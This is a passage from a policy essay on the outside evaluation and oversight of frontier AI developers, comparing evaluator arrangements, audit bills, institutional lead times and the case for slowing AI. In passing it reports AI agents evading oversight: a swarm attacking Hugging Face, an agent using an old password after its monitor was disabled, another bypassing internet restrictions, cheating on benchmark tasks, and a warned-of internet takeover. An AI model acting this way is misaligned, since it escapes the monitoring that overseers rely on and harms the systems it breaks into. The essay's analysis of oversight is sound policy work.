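This is still far less than an employee sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff the team talks to. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. In the invoice case, that job would have meant discovering that engineers had switched off the monitor.

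An institution's adequacy also depends on what it may publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one of those models was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

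Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

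### What METR could and couldn't investigate

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had expert staff, but three people with six days on site could not read all the material. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

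The team's remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the early warnings, and the team had no power to require changes or to return later and check. GovAI says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

The courts may answer some of those questions. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the attack among 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control". Unlike METR, a court can order a company to hand over documents. But litigation is slow, and a company defending a lawsuit has good reason to tell its evaluators less.

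### Audit laws and standards for evaluators

American states have considered several ways to make outside checks less dependent on developers' goodwill. California's SB 813, in the form its sponsor proposed in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. They would have had a strong reason to seek it, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit ratings. The attorney general could have revoked a bad certifier's licence, but a similar power held by Gujarat's regulator hadn't kept auditors honest.

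AB 1405, also from California, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help buyers find out who an auditor is, but it wouldn't change who pays the auditor.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. The main advantage of a legal duty is that developers can't end the audits when they dislike the results. But if developers also choose and pay their auditors, the state should expect some of the problems seen in Gujarat. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it.

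Laws like these also need standards for the evaluators. AEF-1, a standard published by a forum of evaluators in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In October 2026 METR proposed further terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Neither document binds developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic", in which evaluators have no uniform rules and must negotiate with the companies they assess.

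Evaluators also need safe test set-ups. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners, and a standard that covered only independence and access would not have prevented them.

Readers of an audit also need to know how much confidence it justifies. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scheme whose lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. They recommend that level for frontier developers in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Under such a scheme, a six-week pilot and a year of unrestricted access could no longer both be described simply as "independently assessed."

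### Rating the main arrangements

These ratings are judgements about the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, and several could change within months.

| Factor | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the White House Accord | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fair: includes internal systems, but only one developer | Weak: selected tests and training runs | Fair: monitoring at six companies | Fair: several developers, but they can decline | Good: all developers of general-purpose models in the EU market |
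| Access | Good: close to an employee's | Fair: unreleased models, but limited contact with staff | Unknown: no minimum standards yet | Fair: depends on developers and on Washington | Good: can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Skill and resources | Fair: experts, but only six | Fair: experts, but short projects | Unknown: auditors still being hired | Good: more than 100 technical staff | Fair: few safety specialists |
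| Independence | Fair: no veto on findings, but Anthropic chose METR | Weak: OpenAI chose the assessors and approves many team members | Weak: each company hires its auditor | Good: publicly funded | Good: publicly funded |
| Authority to act | Weak: can publish, but can't stop a release | Weak: can publish within limits | Weak: reports go to company directors | Weak: no legal powers | Good: can fine developers and withdraw models |
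| Follow-up | Fair: still on site, but Anthropic needn't act | Weak: only one follow-on project planned | Unknown: no published process | Weak: couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards | Unproven: first investigation still open |

The team that sees a developer's work most closely has no power over it. The AI Office has that power but has not yet shown that it can find a fault and get it fixed. It might do better if it could use its own legal authority to send people like METR's into a company, and pay them with public money. None of the five has yet shown that it can do the whole job, from finding a fault to confirming the repair.

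### The price of strict independence

Defenders of closer ties argue that strict independence makes oversight slower and less expert. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all of the delegated work itself. The people who designed a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and the same is true of a new AI model. A ban on former employees would exclude both leading candidates for scientific adviser to the planned industry body, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, both of whom used to work at OpenAI.

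Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including three or four of the leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and no reason to flatter each other. But they do have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults and copy its methods, so few developers would give them the access METR has at Anthropic.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors can be made more independent without losing much expertise. The researchers kept the same audit firms, rather than bringing in outsiders who knew less about factories, and changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, from which a public body would assign evaluators. As a hypothetical example, if six developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund could support 200 specialists at $600,000 each, including overheads. Former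 employees could take part if they sold their shares and stayed away from their old company for a few years.

Assigning evaluators would still have drawbacks. An assigned team would at first know less about the company than one the company had picked, and developers would worry more about sharing trade secrets with people they hadn't chosen. Reuters notes that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

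Putting the team in place before it has a model to test saves time. Newcomers could spend most of an eight-day testing window learning where the company keeps its records, while people who had already worked in the building for a year could start testing on the first morning.

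## How building time compares with the pace of AI

A team of evaluators can spend a year learning how one company works. A public body with legal powers usually takes longer to set up, and the models it will examine keep improving in the meantime. How far behind it starts depends on how fast AI advances and on the body's lead time, from the decision to build it to the day it starts work.

### Lead times

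Times in the table start from the first formal commitment or proposal, such as the 1974 letter in which scientists asked the NIH for guidelines, or the first bill for a stricter drug law, in 1933. For CERT, they start from the Morris worm. First output means the first rules, warnings or test results, except for METR's team at Anthropic, where it means access.

| Body | Decision to first output | Decision to enforceable power |
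|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | About 1 month | Never had any |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 1 month | None |
| US testing centre (now CAISSI) | 12 months | None after 37 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 13 months | None after 43 months |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | 23 months | 23 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 51 months | 63 months |
| US safety review of new drugs | 60 months | 60 months |

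METR's team had the shortest wait of the AI bodies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the team's access about a month after the company promised it.

The four bodies that started within about a year had no power to compel anyone, and none has gained it since. The three with enforceable powers took between two and just over five years. The NIH was the quickest of those because it could already withhold grants. Seven cases are too few for an average to mean much, but 24 months would be fast for a body with legal powers.

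### How much AI changes in 24 months

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough measure of progress. If it doubles every d months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

On METR's first set of tasks, the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR published results from a larger set, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent scores. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, or a little over four months.

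| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

The 129-day estimate is highly uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 104 to 158 days, which implies anything from 25-fold to 130-fold growth over 24 months. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so cheating makes the longest horizons look longer than they are.

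Over the EU's 63 months, a four-month doubling time would give growth of about 55,000-fold, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far. But the trend could also speed up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Some of that acceleration may already be in the four-month figure.

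### Task length and risk

A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. The hospital's invoice agent needed only seconds to log in with the old password. Whether an agent does something like that depends on what its training rewarded, which systems it can reach and whether a monitor stops it. If safeguards improve quickly enough, risk could fall while task length rises. Risk could also jump after a small gain in ability, if it lets an agent past a defence that stopped every earlier model.

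Task length affects oversight more predictably. Suppose lawmakers draft a rule that a person must check an agent's work at the end of every job, when agents can handle one-hour jobs. If that length doubles every four months, agents can handle 64-hour jobs two years later. The rule still applies, but the person now checks more than a week and a half of work at once. An agent that altered a supplier's orders by mistake on the first morning has had all that time to build on the error. Tests also take longer to run, and evaluators have longer transcripts to read.

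### What sets the pace of building

Slowing AI development gives institutions a chance to catch up, unless it also slows the building of those institutions. Whether it does depends on what motivates people to build them.

Much of the work of building these institutions takes the same amount of time however fast AI advances. Legislatures vote on budgets once a year, security checks on new staff take months, and standards committees have to reach consensus. If calendar time is the main constraint, slower AI progress narrows the gap between institutions and capability. If AI's doubling time rose from four months to eight, growth over a 24-month lead time would fall from 64-fold to 8-fold.

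Advances in capability can also prompt governments to start building these institutions, as ChatGPT did in Britain. In such cases, a slowdown would delay the start. Once begun, the work would still take time, but the models would change less while it was under way.

Incidents complicate the comparison because they can speed up the work of building institutions as well as start it, as the elixir deaths did for the American drug bill. Chatham House argues that a crisis speeds up decisions and weakens vetoes. If slower AI progress means fewer or later accidents, a stalled bill may stay stalled for longer.

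Growth depends on L divided by d, so halving AI's pace leaves an institution further behind only if this effect more than doubles the lead time, for example from 24 months to over 48. That could happen, since the United States took fourteen years to replace its first steamboat law and the Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectorate for half a century. But a slowdown in capability wouldn't stop people from using the agents they already have, so smaller accidents would probably continue. In September 2026 the public was still learning of break-ins from May and June. Even if a disaster would get a law passed sooner, preventing the disaster is usually worth getting the law later.

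The NIH guidelines came from deliberate effort, without a disaster or a deadline. Extra time helps institutions like that develop only if someone uses it to build them.

### The case for an extra year or two

The idea of slowing AI down goes back to at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models offer plenty to learn from, so "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would use the time for alignment research, better safeguards, checks by outside evaluators and public debate.

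He also warned in September that within 6–12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. No body in the table gained enforceable powers that quickly. Even the extra year or two would be about as long as the NIH needed and less than half as long as the EU took. Amodei accepts that laws are slow, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his suggestion that companies set standards together in parallel with legislation.

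Before his essay, employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter opened on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

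The letter's request is modest, but it exposes a difficulty in Amodei's plan. A coordinated slowdown needs agreed measurements, inspectors and someone to judge violations, all of which take time to set up. Anyone who wants a slowdown to gain time to build institutions must therefore first build some of the institutions the slowdown depends on.

### Rivals, fading urgency and slow adoption

The most common objection is that a developer or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American and Chinese models are 6–12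 months apart. A six-week delay is shorter than either gap, but a two-year delay by one country is longer than both.

Governments have not been encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's call with "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with it. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave room for a longer slowdown. If both men overestimate the lead, the extra time would mostly benefit Chinese developers, whom American evaluators can't inspect.

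Fading urgency is harder to measure. Kingdon's policy windows close, and legislators who hear that companies have already slowed down may turn to other problems. But in autumn 2026 the pauses coincided with more political activity, including Australia's plan and a new caucus in Congress. That was partly because companies kept disclosing incidents, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a quiet two-year slowdown.

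Another objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that society already has the time because businesses adopt new technology slowly. This is fairly convincing for institutions that deal with customers. If a hospital won't buy an AI agent to process invoices until 2029, insurers and standards bodies have until then to prepare. But developers use their newest models immediately, for research and in tests.

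Critics on the other side think Amodei wants too little. He has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but for now Anthropic will wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, which is less time than task length takes to double. Six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would gain 12–18 months, which is close to his extra year or two. Both totals assume that developers make no progress in other ways while they wait.

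Häggström wants developers to stop on their own, whatever their rivals do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid having an institution that falls further behind AI each month, but the government would still need people who could tell when a company was about to break the ban.

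### What the pauses of 2026 produced

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. The pause evidently did not solve the problem, because another agent got around its internet restrictions in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

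Anthropic has given more detail about how it used its time. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that it also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't satisfactory by January.

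This is some evidence that companies can turn extra time into safety work, but the companies supplied all of it. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how serious the 18,000 issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway. Most of the work was also done inside the company. METR's team had started before Anthropic announced the delay, and no public body gained a new power because of any of these pauses.

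A single delay also has a limited effect on this comparison. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the whole industry had waited six weeks, the horizon at any later date would be about a fifth shorter. If only Anthropic waits, the most capable model on the market may still arrive on the same day.

### Shorter lead times

Cutting an institution's lead time from 24 months to 12 has the same effect on the formula as halving AI's pace. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold before the institution began work. A government can make much of this cut in lead time without the agreement of rival countries.

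One way for institutions to keep pace with AI is to write plans before anyone needs them. NIST had begun work on AI incidents before the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill it already had. Plans written in a hurry are easier to evade. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Drafting early gives people time to look for loopholes.

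Having permanent staff also saves time. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, which probably helps explain why METR's team could start within about a month. Evaluators with newer partnerships began with less access. A public testing body could also keep trained people inside several developers between major releases, but it would have to persuade a treasury to pay for them in years with little to test.

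Lawmakers can also write rules that take effect when a model reaches a set threshold. Unlike rules with a fixed start date, these take effect sooner if AI progress speeds up. On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models.

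OpenAI's preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers could calculate it often and with little computing power, but their results would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it into pieces in the same way. Better tools or later training can make an agent much more capable without a matching fall in perplexity, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss dangerous progress.

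Temporary powers are the fastest option. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials could act at once because they didn't need a new law. But export controls are designed to restrict foreign access to technology, and they don't provide testers or specify what a developer must fix.

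A law could let a testing body delay a release for, say, 60 days while it examined the model. The power would lapse after a year unless legislators renewed it. That limit would matter because governments can use powers to act quickly badly, as when the Trump administration temporarily kept Britain's AI Security Institute from testing American models early.
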